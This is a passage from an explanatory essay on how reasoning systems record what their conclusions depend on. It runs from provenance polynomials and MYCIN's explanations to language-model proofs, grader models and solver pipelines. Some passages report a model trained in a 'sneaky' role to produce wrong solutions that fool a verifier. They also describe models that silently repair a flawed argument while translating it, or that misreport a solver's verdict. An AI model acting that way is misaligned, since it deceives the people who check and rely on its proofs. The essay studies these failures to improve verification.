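the sum, over all its derivation trees, of the product of the variables at the leaves.

The two results have the polynomials 2s² + rs and 2r² + rs. The first polynomial represents three derivations, two that use s twice and one that uses r and s. Setting r to zero reduces the first polynomial to 2s² and the second to zero.

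Green and colleagues give variables only to facts, but the same algebra works if rules have them too. The polynomial for "Anne is tired" is then

f1·r1·r2 + f2·r3

with one term for each support. Writing 0 for a deleted premise and 1 for one that remains, deleting F1 gives 0·1·1 + 1·1 = 1, so the conclusion still has a proof. Deleting F1 and F2 gives 0. With nothing deleted the result is 2, the number of proofs.

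The variables can take other values. Green and colleagues prove that the same polynomial works for any system of values in which addition and multiplication obey a few familiar laws (a *commutative semiring*). The values can be true and false, with "or" for addition and "and" for multiplication. They can also be events in probability theory. Suppose that each of the five premises in Anne's polynomial has a 90% chance of being true, independently of the others. The three premises about her job are all true with probability 0.9³, or about 73%, and the two about the baby are both true with probability 0.9², or 81%. The chance that at least one support is entirely true is 1 − 0.27 × 0.19, or about 95%. Someone given only one of the two proofs would underestimate how well founded the conclusion is.

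Polynomials contain more information than de Kleer's labels. The label for 2s² + rs would be just {s}, because s alone is enough, which makes r unnecessary in {r, s}. To turn a polynomial into a label, one ignores the coefficients and powers and then deletes every term that includes all the variables of another. The extra detail causes a problem when rules can be circular. Suppose we add a rule that anyone married to a tired person is tired. Anne is tired because of the baby, so her husband is tired, so Anne is tired again. The conclusion that Anne is tired now has infinitely many derivation trees, and Green and colleagues have to replace polynomials with infinite series. The label stays short, because repeating the loop can only add assumptions to a set that was already sufficient. The new rule can't show on its own that either of them is tired, so without the baby and the job, both their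 labels would be empty.

### Unsatisfiable cores and Lean's axiom list

Solvers instead find supports by deriving a contradiction from the premises and the negated conclusion. An *unsatisfiable core* is a subset of these statements that is contradictory by itself. The resolution proof in the previous section used F1, R1, R2 and "Anne is not tired", so those four statements form a core. Removing the negated conclusion leaves {F1, R1, R2}, a set of premises from which the conclusion follows.

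Like the leaves of a proof, a core that comes straight from a solver may contain unnecessary statements. A simple way to shrink the core is to remove one statement at a time and rerun the solver. If the remaining statements are still contradictory, the removed statement stays out. Otherwise it goes back in. If we start with all six statements about Anne and remove F1 first, we end with {F2, R3} and the negated conclusion. Removing F2 first gives {F1, R1, R2} instead. The user gets only one support, and the order of the list alone can determine which one.

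The negated conclusion should be in the core. If it isn't, the premises contradict each other, and the solver could also have "proved" that Anne is not tired. If the solver reported only that the conclusion follows, readers would not see this contradiction.

In Lean, the command `#print axioms` followed by a theorem's name lists every axiom the theorem's proof uses, including those it uses indirectly through other theorems. For most of Mathlib, the list contains at most three standard axioms, one of which is a form of the axiom of choice. If the proof or any theorem it relies on has a gap marked with `sorry`, the list includes an axiom called `sorryAx`.

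The command lists the axioms that one proof uses. If F1 to F3 and R1 to R3 were axioms in Lean, the list for the proof through Anne's job would be F1, R1, R2, and it would not show that a proof through the baby would also work. The list may also include axioms that the theorem doesn't need, since Lean's automated tactics often use the axiom of choice for statements that can be proved without it. The list leaves out conditions that are part of the theorem itself. If the theorem read "if these six statements hold, Anne is tired", the command would report no axioms, and the reader would have to look for the premises in the theorem's statement. The reader also has to decide whether an unfamiliar axiom on the list is legitimate.

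### Conclusions that rest on a missing fact

So far, a conclusion could be lost only by deleting something. Many practical rule systems also draw conclusions from what their records don't contain. A traveller who finds no 3 a.m. train in the timetable concludes that there isn't one. Suppose the hospital replaces R1 with a more careful rule:

R1*: A nurse works nights unless the records show that the nurse is on leave.

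There is no record that Anne is on leave, so the program concludes that she works nights and is tired. The leaves of this proof are F1, R1* and R2. Then a clerk adds the fact that Anne is on leave. F1, R1* and R2 are all still in place, but the conclusion that she works nights no longer follows. This cannot happen in ordinary logic, where adding premises never invalidates a proof. Reasoning in which new information can remove old conclusions is called *nonmonotonic*.

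A plain list of leaves shows what the program found in the records but not what it looked for and didn't find, and this conclusion depends on both. A reader who wanted to know what might overturn the conclusion would check F1, R1* and R2. The wording of R1* might lead the reader to ask about leave, but nothing in the list shows that the program searched for an entry about Anne. Provenance polynomials in their original form don't help, because Green and colleagues deal only with queries without negation.

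Doyle's system did record such dependence. As de Kleer explains, each of its justifications had an *inlist* of statements that must be believed and an *outlist* of statements that must not be. For "Anne works nights", the inlist would contain F1 and R1*, and the outlist "Anne is on leave". When the clerk enters the leave, the justification fails and the system withdraws the conclusion. De Kleer also warns against confusing lack of belief in a statement with belief in its negation. If Anne's file has no entry for leave, she may be at work, or she may be on leave that the clerk has not yet entered.

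### What MYCIN showed physicians

MYCIN, which researchers at Stanford built in the 1970s, showed users such records. It diagnosed serious infections and recommended antibiotics, using several hundred rules from medical experts. It worked backwards from a goal, such as identifying a bacterium, to the facts needed to reach it, and asked a physician for many of those facts. Each rule had a number indicating how strongly it supported its conclusion.

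Scott, Clancey and colleagues (1977), in *Methods for Generating Explanations*, reproduce part of a session with MYCIN. Question 15 is whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. The physician types WHY instead of answering, and MYCIN displays Rule 037. The organism is already known to be rod-shaped, gram-negative (a result of a standard staining test) and able to live with or without oxygen. Under the rule, if the patient also caught the infection outside hospital, there is strong evidence (0.8) that the organism belongs to the enterobacteriaceae, a large family that includes many gut bacteria. A second WHY brings up Rule 003, which uses the family to help identify the organism.

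HOW moves down the proof tree from a statement towards the leaves, while WHY moves up to the goals the statement serves. When the physician asks how MYCIN established that the organism can live with or without oxygen, it cites Rule 027. The staining result is a leaf, so when the physician asks how MYCIN established it, the program replies "You said so" and gives the number of the earlier question.

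MYCIN took these answers from a *history tree* that it built during the session. For each goal, the tree recorded the questions MYCIN asked, the rules it tried, and the condition that stopped each failed rule. Recording the failures was useful because some of MYCIN's conclusions depended on facts being missing.

*Interactive Transfer of Expertise* (Davis, 1979) describes TEIRESIAS, a program that helped experts correct MYCIN's rules. In one session, MYCIN lists *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* among the likely causes of an infection, and the expert disagrees. TEIRESIAS displays the rule responsible, Rule 184, whose first condition is that the organism's family is "not known". The expert says the rule is correct but this condition should have been false. TEIRESIAS then lists two rules that could have identified the family and marks the condition that failed in each. The expert finds nothing wrong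 with those rules, concludes that a rule is missing, and types it in. MYCIN can now infer the family, so Rule 184 no longer applies.

Davis had deliberately created the fault by deleting a rule so that he could repair it, but the example still shows that a missing fact can be far removed from the conclusion it affects. Every rule behind the wrong diagnosis was correct, and the recorded premises were not at fault. The expert found the cause only because the program had recorded which rules did not fire.

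### Clancey's objection

Clancey later tried to use MYCIN's rules to teach medical students, through a tutoring program called GUIDON. This went badly, for reasons that Clancey (1983) analyses in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*. MYCIN could show which rules it had applied, but it had no information about why those rules were right. One of them was, in essence:

If the patient is under 8 years old, don't prescribe tetracycline.

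MYCIN's rule excludes tetracycline based on the patient's age because the drug binds to growing bone and permanently blackens the teeth, but the rule doesn't mention bones or teeth. A student who asked how MYCIN had ruled out the drug would get a correct answer, consisting of the rule and the patient's age, but it would explain very little.

The missing reason matters for treatment as well as teaching. A physician who knows that the rule against tetracycline protects a child's teeth will break it if an infection is likely to kill the child and the drug would cure it. Someone who knows only the rule can't tell that this case is an exception. The trace also printed every condition in the same form, whatever its purpose. A rule about meningitis in alcoholics requires the patient to be over 17, not as medical evidence but because the rule's writers assumed that younger patients are not alcoholics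 and wanted to spare physicians a pointless question. This condition would block a relevant rule for a 16-year-old who drinks heavily, and the trace would not distinguish it from a finding about the disease.

MYCIN could not answer some questions that a physician might mean by WHY, such as why the program was pursuing one hypothesis before another. Often the only reason was that it tried rules in the order in which people had entered them.

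Adding reasons to the rules is difficult. Clancey found that experts often could not explain rules they followed every day, and that any explanation can itself be explained further. Explaining the tetracycline rule, for example, soon requires the theory of chemical bonds. A satisfying explanation can also be false. Medical students learned to associate low glucose in the spinal fluid with bacterial meningitis by thinking of bacteria eating the glucose. Research had discredited this explanation, but it was still a good way to remember the rule.

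*Representation and Use of Explicit Justifications for Knowledge Base Refinement* (1985) proposes storing with each rule the beliefs that support it, so that when the rule fails, a program can look for the faulty belief. In Anne's example, R1 would then have a support, perhaps the ward's staffing policy. A change in the policy would show up as a threat to R1, but the policy would now be the leaf, with no support of its own.

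Clancey's criticism is correct, but it applies to readers who don't know the subject. Davis's expert knew enough medicine to judge Rule 184 without an explanation, but could not have guessed which of several hundred rules had produced the diagnosis or which condition had allowed it. The trace showed both, which narrowed any disagreement about the diagnosis to one line. The student can't judge that line independently and can only accept it or look it up. Clancey also came to expect less of written justifications, and in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (1993) describes them as after-the-fact design rationales, which help later readers understand why someone wrote a rule but don't prove that the rule is correct.

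### The cost of tracking supports

A conclusion can have far more supports than it has premises. Suppose a patient is fit for surgery only if 20 conditions hold, and either of two tests can establish each condition. The records then contain 40 test results. Each support picks one test per condition, so there are 2²⁰ supports, more than a million. With 30 conditions there would be over a billion.

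De Kleer knew that n assumptions can form 2ⁿ different sets, but thought the system practical even with 1,000 assumptions, reasoning that problems that force it to consider all the sets are hard to construct. But DeCoste (1991) reported that labels tend to grow combinatorially as problems become more complex. DeCoste's version of the system can compress an entire label into a single assumption, which avoids computing the full label but makes answering questions somewhat slower. The surgery example suggests that DeCoste's concern was justified, since a realistic problem can easily have two ways to establish each of several conditions.

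A program often doesn't need to write out all the supports. The polynomial for the surgery example can stay in the form (a₁ + b₁)(a₂ + b₂)…(a₂₀ + b₂₀), which expands to about a million terms only if someone multiplies it out. Deleting test a₁ means replacing it with 0, which leaves b₁ in the first bracket. A program can instead keep a single support and derive the conclusion again if that support fails. *CPUNeSy* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach for a system in which a language model proposes facts and rules and an ordinary program draws the conclusions. Each stored conclusion has a certificate containing its derivation and source premises. When someone erases a premise, the system is designed to discard every stored conclusion whose certificate depends on it. If the certificate for Anne's tiredness went through her job, erasing F1 would discard the conclusion, and the program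 would have to derive it again through the baby. This approach takes little computation and is safe, but the certificate alone doesn't show whether a premise is indispensable or just the one the program happened to use.

All these methods also need someone to write the rules. Davis notes that assembling the rules and facts for a system like MYCIN by hand could take several person-years. In ordinary arguments, people leave many of the rules unstated. Feng and Hunter (2026), in *Making Implicit Premises Explicit in Logical Understanding of Enthymemes*, give the example of someone who says that the forecast predicts rain, so you should take an umbrella. The conclusion needs a further premise, such as that if the forecast predicts rain, you should take an umbrella. Feng and Hunter use a language model to suggest such premises, translate everything into logic and use a solver to test whether the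 conclusion now follows. The solver can confirm that it follows from a suggested premise, but it would also follow from "always take an umbrella", and the solver cannot determine which premise the speaker had in mind. The same problem arises when the argument is a language model's own written reasoning.

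## How language models write proofs as text and how that text is judged

MYCIN could reach a conclusion only by applying a rule from its list. A language model has no list of permitted steps. It writes a proof the way it writes a recipe, one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. From everything written so far, including the premises and the question, it computes a probability for each token in its vocabulary. A sampling procedure picks one according to those probabilities and adds it to the text, and the cycle repeats. If T stands for the premises, Q for the question and t₁ to tₙ for the tokens of a proof, the probability that the model writes exactly this proof is

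P(t₁ | T, Q) × P(t₂ | T, Q, t₁) × … × P(tₙ | T, Q, t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

Training on good arguments makes valid continuations likely, but sampling can still produce an invalid one. Given the six statements about Anne and the opening words "Anne is tall, so she is", a good model will assign "tired" a low probability, but not zero. If the sampler picks it, the sentence becomes part of the input for the rest of the proof, whereas the checker for Anne's world would have stopped at that step.

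The reader therefore has only a success rate to go on, and it applies only to questions like those in the test.

### How mistakes add up

If each step of a proof is valid with probability p, independently of the others, then all n steps are valid with probability pⁿ. At 99% per step, a 50-step proof is fully valid about 60% of the time.

| Chance that a step is valid | 10 steps | 50 steps | 500 steps |
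|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90.4% | 60.5% | 0.7% |
| 99.9% | 99.0% | 95.1% | 60.6% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99.5% | 95.1% |

A model that makes a tenth as many mistakes per step can write proofs ten times as long with about the same chance of success. This is encouraging if models keep improving, but research proofs can run to hundreds of pages.

The calculation is only a rough guide because the steps in a real proof vary in risk and are not independent. A 50-step proof might have 49 routine steps, each 99.99% likely to be valid, and one difficult step with a 60% chance. The proof again has about a 60% chance of being valid, but nearly all the risk is in the difficult step, so a reader who can find that step has much less to check.

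Mistakes in model-written proofs come in clusters. A model that misreads a rule is likely to misapply it every time it comes up. For the same average number of mistakes, clustering produces more proofs with none and more with several. An early mistake can also make later ones more likely, because the model continues from text that contains it. Even if every later step follows correctly from the faulty line, the conclusion may be worthless.

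Finally, a model can check and revise its own draft. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier system that had language models do this repeatedly and solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Revision can remove bad steps from the first draft, but how much it helps depends on how well the model recognises them.

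### From true-or-false answers to written proofs

Researchers have measured this using the small English worlds of Clark and colleagues. Their 2020 model, RuleTaker, read the facts, the rules and a statement, and answered only true or false, without giving reasons. In these worlds, a statement with no proof counts as false. Saha and colleagues report that RuleTaker answered 99.2% of questions correctly when the proofs had a depth of up to five. *Depth* here means the number of rule applications in the longest chain, so the proof through Anne's job has depth 2 and the proof through the baby has depth 1. On hand-written rules about birds and electric circuits, RuleTaker answered 80.1% correctly.

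PRover, which Saha and colleagues introduced later that year, also outputs a proof as a graph of facts and rules. The model scores every possible link, and an optimisation program then chooses the set of links with the best total score that meets certain conditions. For example, the graph must be connected, and no link may run from one fact to another. These conditions rule out many malformed graphs, but they apply only to the proof's shape, so they would allow a link from F3 (Anne is tall) to R3 (anyone with a newborn is tired), even though being tall doesn't satisfy the rule.

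Saha and colleagues score a proof by comparing it with reference proofs. A program generated the worlds from formal rules and then put them into English, so a program can also list the correct proofs of each answer. PRover's graph scores one point if it exactly matches a proof on the list and zero otherwise. PRover got 87.1% of proofs right overall. On the deepest questions, at depth 5, 99.3% of its answers were correct but only 65.1% of its proofs were, so about a third of its correct answers came with a wrong proof.

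PRover's mistakes were clustered in a minority of proofs. On average, it found about six of the seven links in a depth-5 proof. If each link independently had a 6/7 chance of being right, only (6/7)⁷ of the proofs, or 34%, would have all seven, but the actual figure was almost twice as high.

When PRover selected the wrong set of facts and rules at depth 5, 42% of its selections left out some of what was needed but added nothing unnecessary, and 25% included everything needed plus unnecessary extras. Anyone using these proofs to see what an answer depends on would therefore miss premises more often than they would find unnecessary ones. Proofs were also harder to learn than answers. With 10,000 training examples instead of 70,000, PRover answered 87.1% of questions correctly but got both the answer and the proof right for only 42.7%.

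### All at once or one inference at a time

In *ProofWriter*, Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark (2020) replaced the graph-building components with a language model that writes the proof as text. They built it on T5, an 11-billion-parameter model from Google, and compared two ways of using it.

In the first method, the model reads the premises and the question and writes the answer and the entire proof at once. In the second method, it reads only the premises and writes one new conclusion, along with the rule and facts it follows from. A simple program adds the conclusion to the premises and runs the model again. For Anne, the first round might add "Anne works nights" and the second "Anne is tired". When the model finds nothing more to add, it writes "None". The program then looks for the question among the conclusions and assembles the proof from the recorded steps.

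Both methods did well on proofs no deeper than those in their training. To see what happened beyond that, Tafjord and colleagues trained both on worlds with questions of depth 3 or less and tested them up to depth 5. The percentages of correct proofs were:

| Depth of proof | Whole proof at once | One inference at a time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.7 | 95.4 |
| 2 | 98.2 | 91.7 |
| 3 | 93.4 | 90.4 |
| 4 | 69.9 | 88.9 |
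| 5 | 27.4 | 87.8 |

Ordinary accumulation of errors cannot explain the collapse in the middle column. If the model had stayed as reliable per level as it was at depth 3, it would have scored about 0.934^(5/3), or 89%, at depth 5. A version trained on proofs up to depth 5 scored 89.3%. The model had learned to write proofs of the lengths it had seen in training, and a longer proof was a new kind of task. For the step-by-step method, the same calculation predicts 85% at depth 5, close to the 87.8% it achieved. With this method, the model writes one inference at a time, a task it has already learned, however long the proof is.

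Answer scores alone would have given little indication that many of the proofs were wrong. In a second version of the test, where statements could also be "unknown", the all-at-once model answered 93.7% of the depth-5 questions correctly but gave a correct proof for only 35.1%.

Even these proof scores are lenient, because Tafjord and colleagues ignored intermediate conclusions when comparing the systems, as PRover's graphs didn't contain any. A proof could thus cite the right facts and rules, state a wrong result halfway through, and still count as correct. They also checked the steps separately, by asking the model whether each stated conclusion followed from the facts and rule cited for it. At depth 5, in the test shown in the table, 27.4% of the questions had a proof that counted as correct, but only 13.8% had one that also passed this check. A step that fails the check isn't necessarily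 wrong, since the model is checking its own steps, but the model was nearly perfect on such one-step questions.

The step-by-step method also transferred better to the handwritten rules about birds and circuits, with 97.0% correct proofs against 84.5%. Its main drawback is that it wastes work by deriving everything it can before looking at the question, and the growing list of conclusions can exceed the amount of text the model can read. Tafjord and colleagues call its proofs faithful because the model actually took each step, but the steps may still be invalid.

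FaiRR, which Soumya Sanyal, Harman Singh and Xiang Ren introduced in 2022, divides each inference further. One model selects a rule, a second selects relevant facts, and a third writes the conclusion from that selection alone. If the third model receives only "Anne is a nurse" and "Nurses work nights", it can't use other details from the text. It can still write the wrong conclusion, but a reader can see which of the three models made the mistake.

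Unlike these systems, which received their premises from the user, Entailer, published in 2022 by the three researchers behind ProofWriter, has to supply its own. It starts from a possible answer to a question, such as one from a school science test, and writes premises that would imply it. It then judges whether each premise is true and whether the answer follows, and it can repeat the process to support the premises. If someone asked whether Anne the nurse was tired without providing R1 and R2, a system like this could propose them itself. However, it can judge a false premise to be true. Because there was no list of correct proofs to compare with, people judged the results and found that over 70% of the chains clearly showed how the answer followed.

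The evaluators could score the earlier English proofs automatically because they had started with a formal version of every problem, which they hid from the model. Users who ask a new question in ordinary language don't have a formal version, so someone has to read the proof to judge it.

### Proofs that need expert readers

By 2026, tests of language-model proofs had moved from simple questions, such as whether Charlie is quiet, to problems that mathematicians could not solve. First Proof, a project run by mathematicians, collects problems that came up in its contributors' own research. For its second batch, the organisers gave four AI systems the problems and had two or three mathematicians referee each proof.

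Barkallah and colleagues used the reports to build a test for automatic graders. They started with 39 proofs, dropped those from one system because they had so many errors, and kept only the ones on which all the referees agreed. Of the remaining 16, the referees considered three essentially flawless and wanted major revisions to the other 13. Three out of 16 is not a success rate for AI mathematics in general, because the organisers had chosen problems that no leading model could solve at the time of release, and the selection left out proofs that divided the referees.

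The referees' objections show what can go wrong in free text that looks like mathematics. One proof relied on an incorrect and imprecise definition of a central concept. Another included the claim it needed to prove, that a certain operation reversed every relation of one kind, with no calculation or argument to support it. A checker would reject a symbolic proof with this second kind of gap. In prose, a phrase like "this is precisely" can hide the gap, and a reader has to know the subject well enough to notice it.

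OpenAI's October 2026 release gave readers the same task on a much larger scale. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), the company had given its model about 4,000 open problems and reported results on 372 of them. OpenAI classed 63% of these as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result took computing equivalent to roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro, so writing the manuscripts was quick compared with refereeing them. *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors* (Chen, 2026) reports that the accompanying notes warned of possible errors in results without formal proofs.

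A single sign error led to the three withdrawals. According to Retraction Watch, it invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. The simple pⁿ calculation assumes that each mistake affects only one proof, but a mistake can invalidate several manuscripts if they cite one another. Leech and colleagues describe another case where this dependence matters, a 62-page proof that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions. The proof uses two new results from other manuscripts in the release, so a reader has to check those results as well as the 62 pages.

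Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI had repaired 14 other proofs by 10 October, which they consider normal for research mathematics. The withdrawals and repairs don't give an error rate for the release, because they include only the mistakes found in the first four days.

The 45% of manuscripts with Lean code are probably more reliable than the rest because a checker will not accept a calculation with the wrong sign, although some of that code leaves out the paper's main theorem. None of the three withdrawn manuscripts had Lean code, but this is weak evidence that such code makes a manuscript more reliable. One mistake caused all three withdrawals, so they count as a single observation, and a manuscript chosen at random would have had a 55% chance of lacking Lean code anyway.

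### People and models as graders

Researchers measure other ways of judging free text against the judgments of expert referees, so most of these measurements can't show how often the experts themselves accept a wrong proof or reject a right one. Experts can miss errors. For a second test, Barkallah and colleagues collected 100 mathematics papers posted online between 2023 and 2025 whose authors later corrected a specific lemma or theorem. Most of these authors presumably believed their proofs when they posted them. The collection contains 109 such errors, but it can't show how common they are, since it includes only papers in which someone found a mistake.

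Mathematicians also judge a proof by more than its text. The Zulip Chat Archive's *Discussion* (2025) records an exchange among Lean users about AI-written proofs. In it, Emily Riehl argues that human proofs are more reliable than their written versions suggest, because the authors can often supply a missing argument, and the theorem is often true even when the proof has a mistake. When a model has produced a proof in minutes, the reader may not be able to ask an author who has thought about the problem for a year.

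A cheaper option is a *grader model*, a language model that reads a proof and lists its mistakes. Its *recall* is the share of the real errors it finds. If recall is low, bad proofs pass. Its *precision* is the share of its objections that correspond to real errors. If precision is low, people spend time on objections to good steps or reject proofs they should accept.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 found about 13 of the 24 known errors in the 16 refereed research proofs (a recall of 0.54). It missed the other 11 even though Barkallah and colleagues had told it to look up definitions, check every cited result and search for counterexamples. About a quarter of its objections matched nothing the referees had identified (a precision of 0.76). Newer models may do better, but they also write longer and harder proofs.

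In the test on refereed proofs, running the plain grader several times and rejecting a proof if any run found a mistake added almost nothing to the grader's recall. If each run independently caught an error half the time, eight runs would all miss it only once in 256 attempts, but a model that overlooks a mistake once tends to overlook it again. More runs also produce more false objections, each of which can cause a good proof to be rejected.

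The grader may have the same weaknesses as the model that wrote the proof. Barkallah and colleagues cite a study in which a system alternated between writing proofs and grading them. It got stuck on attempts that all contained the same basic mistake, which the grader kept accepting. The solution was to take out the doubtful claim and have the model examine it in a fresh context, without the surrounding argument.

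### Training models to write clearly

Researchers can also help readers by training models for *legibility*, which means writing proofs that are easier to judge. In 2024 Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI found that rewarding a model only for correct answers to school mathematics problems could make its solutions harder to follow. They therefore trained the model together with a smaller one, the *verifier*, that learned to judge whether a solution was correct. In its "helpful" role, the larger model earned a reward for correct solutions that the verifier accepted, and in its "sneaky" role, for incorrect solutions that the verifier accepted. The sneaky solutions trained the verifier to detect persuasive mistakes.

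As training progressed, people with limited time judged the helpful solutions more accurately, even though the training had used a model as the reader. They also judged the sneaky ones less accurately. The same method can therefore teach a model to write clear proofs or convincing false ones, depending on what it rewards. This makes it risky to take rewards from a grader that sometimes accepts bad proofs.

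### Pseudo-formalization

Barkallah and colleagues propose a format between ordinary prose and Lean. A *pseudo-formal proof* consists of modules written in natural language, each with its own premises, conclusion and argument. One map records which modules use the conclusions of which others, and it may not contain circles. A second records which assumptions a module inherits, so that "in this section, S is a vector space" need not appear in every lemma. The verification then has four steps:

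1. A language model translates the original proof into modules. Optionally, it compares the result with the original and corrects differences.
2. The model examines each module separately. It sees the premises, the argument and the statements of any other modules used, and it assumes that those other modules are correct.
3. A "calibrator", which is also a language model, reads all the objections and decides which ones matter. An author preparing a paper for publication might want to hear about typing errors, while someone deciding whether the theorem is true would not.
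4. The whole procedure runs several times, and the proof passes only if every run accepts it.

In one olympiad solution, an early module proved that a set S of numbers could not contain both d and −d. A later lemma used this as if it meant that all the nonzero numbers in S had the same sign. The set {1, −2} satisfies the first condition but not the second. In a long proof, a reader might remember the earlier result only vaguely and accept the step. Here the grader had the exact earlier statement next to the argument that used it, and caught the mistake.

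Language models tend to perform worse as their input grows, and Barkallah and colleagues designed the format to avoid this. In their tests, the amount of text the grader needed for one module did not increase with the length of the proof. Like ProofWriter's step-by-step method, the format splits one long task into many short ones.

The plain grader and the pseudo-formal method performed as follows:

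| Proofs | Result for the plain grader | Result for pseudo-formalization |
|---|---|---|
| 200 AI-written solutions to competition problems | Found about 90% of the faulty steps after eight runs | Found about 90% as well, with 28% fewer false objections per proof |
| 100 papers with 109 known errors | Missed roughly 40% of the errors after eight runs | Also missed roughly 40%, but found more errors than the plain grader and raised fewer false alarms |
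| 16 refereed research proofs with 24 known errors | Recall 0.54, precision 0.76 in one run | Recall 0.66, precision 0.77 in one run |

Even with this improvement, a first run misses about a third of the errors in the refereed proofs, a recall of 0.66. Two independent runs would raise recall to about 0.88, but repeated runs raised it only to 0.71 in practice.

These figures count errors, but someone reading a proof wants to know whether to accept it. A wrong proof gets through only if the grader misses every mistake in it, so a proof with several mistakes is easier to catch than one with a single mistake. The rate at which graders reject correct proofs is harder to estimate because the refereed set has only three correct proofs. In the collection of papers, an objection that matches no known error might be a false alarm or might point to a mistake that the author never noticed.

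A model that translates a flawed argument may repair it without saying so. For example, when putting the free-text proof about Anne into modules, it might add the missing rule that people who work nights are tired, and the grader would then approve an argument that wasn't in the original. Barkallah and colleagues found that comparing the translation with the original improved the results, although their method did better than the plain grader even without that step. Other systems translate the written steps into formal logic and use a solver to check them. This removes the grader's mistakes, but the translation can still be wrong.

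### Coverage and readability

Riehl proposed in the Lean discussion that mathematicians should not accept AI-written text as a proof until someone has formalized it. She worried that "vibe proving" could flood the literature with plausible but incorrect mathematics. She deliberately set a higher standard for models than for people.

Several objections in the discussion were about what this rule would exclude. Jason Rute pointed out that in many areas of mathematics it was hard to get a proof into Lean, let alone all the background it depends on, so a researcher who found a short argument with AI's help and fully understood it would be unable to publish it. Timothy Chow added that if admitting to using a model meant months of formalization, while hiding it required no extra work, many people would hide it. Tao expected a compromise in which authors formalize the most delicate part of a paper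 and take the lemmas it needs from the ordinary literature.

In mathematics, the objection that formal proofs take too much effort has weakened considerably. In November 2025, Chow could still cite a struggle of several days to prove in Lean a fact so simple that a normal paper would have stated it without proof. A year later, *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) gave instructions that any mathematician who subscribes to a leading AI model can use to verify their own papers. Buzzard, who introduced the article, wrote that he probably wouldn't have believed it in 2024.

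Outside mathematics, free-text proofs can still address far more questions than symbolic ones. A patient might ask whether a new symptom is a side effect of a drug, or a tenant whether a clause in a lease is enforceable. A language model can write an argument on either question immediately, and an expert can judge it. For a symbolic proof, someone would first have to write down the relevant medicine or law as formal premises, and as Davis found with MYCIN, that can take years. Much of the dispute may also be about the premises, which people can qualify and argue over in prose as they go.

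Free text also offers an argument that people can read. In the Lean discussion, Tao valued what human authors convey beyond correctness, such as why the parts of an argument come in a certain order or what earlier attempts taught them. A machine-generated proof may pass every check and contain none of this, even if it is written in prose. The mathematics blogger theHigherGeometer (2026) relayed a comment that most, perhaps all, of OpenAI's manuscripts were hard to read even for experts. OpenAI has promised to improve the exposition in future releases. One reader asked Claude to rewrite a paper from the release and received a clearer version. Such a version makes mistakes in the argument easier to find, but a language model also wrote it token by token, so it can contain new mistakes.

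## Joining a language model to a solver or proof assistant

A language model can write an argument about almost any question, but the way it writes doesn't rule out invalid steps. Researchers therefore combine it with a solver, which takes only valid steps if it works correctly. The solver can't read a lease or a medical abstract, so the model handles the ordinary language and the solver does the deduction.

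*Analyzing the Narration Gap in LLM-Solver Loops* (Huang and Deng, 2026) divides the work of a system that joins a language model to a solver into three operations. In *formalization*, the model translates the user's question q into a formula φ. In *decision*, a solver works on φ and returns a verdict v with a certificate c, and a checker confirms that c establishes v. In *narration*, the model turns v into the answer a that the user reads.

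Suppose the question is whether Anne must be tired, given the six statements about her.

| Operation | What happens | Who or what does it | Covered by the certificate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formalization | The six statements become formulas, with "Anne is not tired" added | Language model | No |
| Decision | The verdict is "unsatisfiable", with a resolution proof as the certificate | Solver, then checker | Yes |
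| Narration | "Yes, Anne must be tired." | Language model | No |

Huang and Deng also define what it means for each operation to go right. Let φ* be a formula that captures what the user meant, D(φ) the correct verdict on φ, and ρ the fixed rule that turns verdicts into answers (here, "unsatisfiable" means yes and "satisfiable" means no). The three conditions are:

- formalization: D(φ) = D(φ*)
- decision: v = D(φ)
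- narration: the conclusion stated in a is ρ(v)

If all three conditions hold, the user reads the right answer, because ρ(v) = ρ(D(φ)) = ρ(D(φ*)). The certificate establishes only the second condition, and models make mistakes in the other two operations.

The condition on formalization requires only the right verdict, so an inaccurate formula can meet it. A model could reverse R3 to say that everyone who is tired has a newborn, and the verdict would still be "unsatisfiable" because of Anne's job. Two mistakes can also cancel out if a bad formula leads to the wrong verdict and the model then misreports that verdict. A correct answer is therefore weak evidence that the formula was accurate.

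### When the solver produces the answer

Three systems from 2023 established the basic design. In *Logic-LM* (Pan, Albalak and colleagues, 2023), a model translates each problem for one of four solvers, depending on the type of problem. One problem is to decide whether the Netflix show *Black Mirror* is popular, given that Karen binge-watches every popular Netflix show, downloads a Netflix show if and only if she binge-watches it, and does not download *Black Mirror*.

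GPT-4 wrote a formula for each sentence, with the sentence beside it. In slightly shortened form, the important ones are:

- Netflix(x) and Popular(x) → Binge(Karen, x)
- Netflix(x) and Binge(Karen, x) ↔ Download(Karen, x)
- Netflix(BlackMirror) and not Download(Karen, BlackMirror)

The double arrow means "if and only if". Karen did not download *Black Mirror*, so the second formula implies that she did not binge-watch it. The first formula implies that she would have binge-watched it if it were popular. It therefore isn't popular, and the solver returns "false".

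The answer is right, but the second formula is stronger than the English because it also implies that Karen downloads only Netflix shows. If asked about her podcasts, the solver would "prove" that every podcast she downloads is a Netflix show.

In *SatLM* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2023), a solver does the planning as well as the calculation. In earlier systems, the model wrote a short program for a computer to run, which prevented arithmetic errors but still required the model to work out the order of the calculations. In SatLM the model only states the constraints, such as x + y = 3 and x − y = 1, and the solver finds that x = 2 and y = 1. On word problems that call for systems of equations, SatLM got 69.4% right, compared with 43.4% for model-written programs and 46.5% for plain written reasoning. On a general set of school word problems, it had no advantage over programs (71.8% against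 72.7%), presumably because many of those problems already present the calculations in a workable order.

An experiment in *LINC* (Olausson, Gu and colleagues, 2023) helps separate the benefit of the solver from that of writing formulas. When models wrote the formulas and then answered without a solver, they generally did no better than when asked for the answer directly. With a solver, GPT-4 answered 98.3% of questions about the small ProofWriter worlds correctly, 26 points more than with written reasoning, and its accuracy hardly fell as the proofs got deeper.

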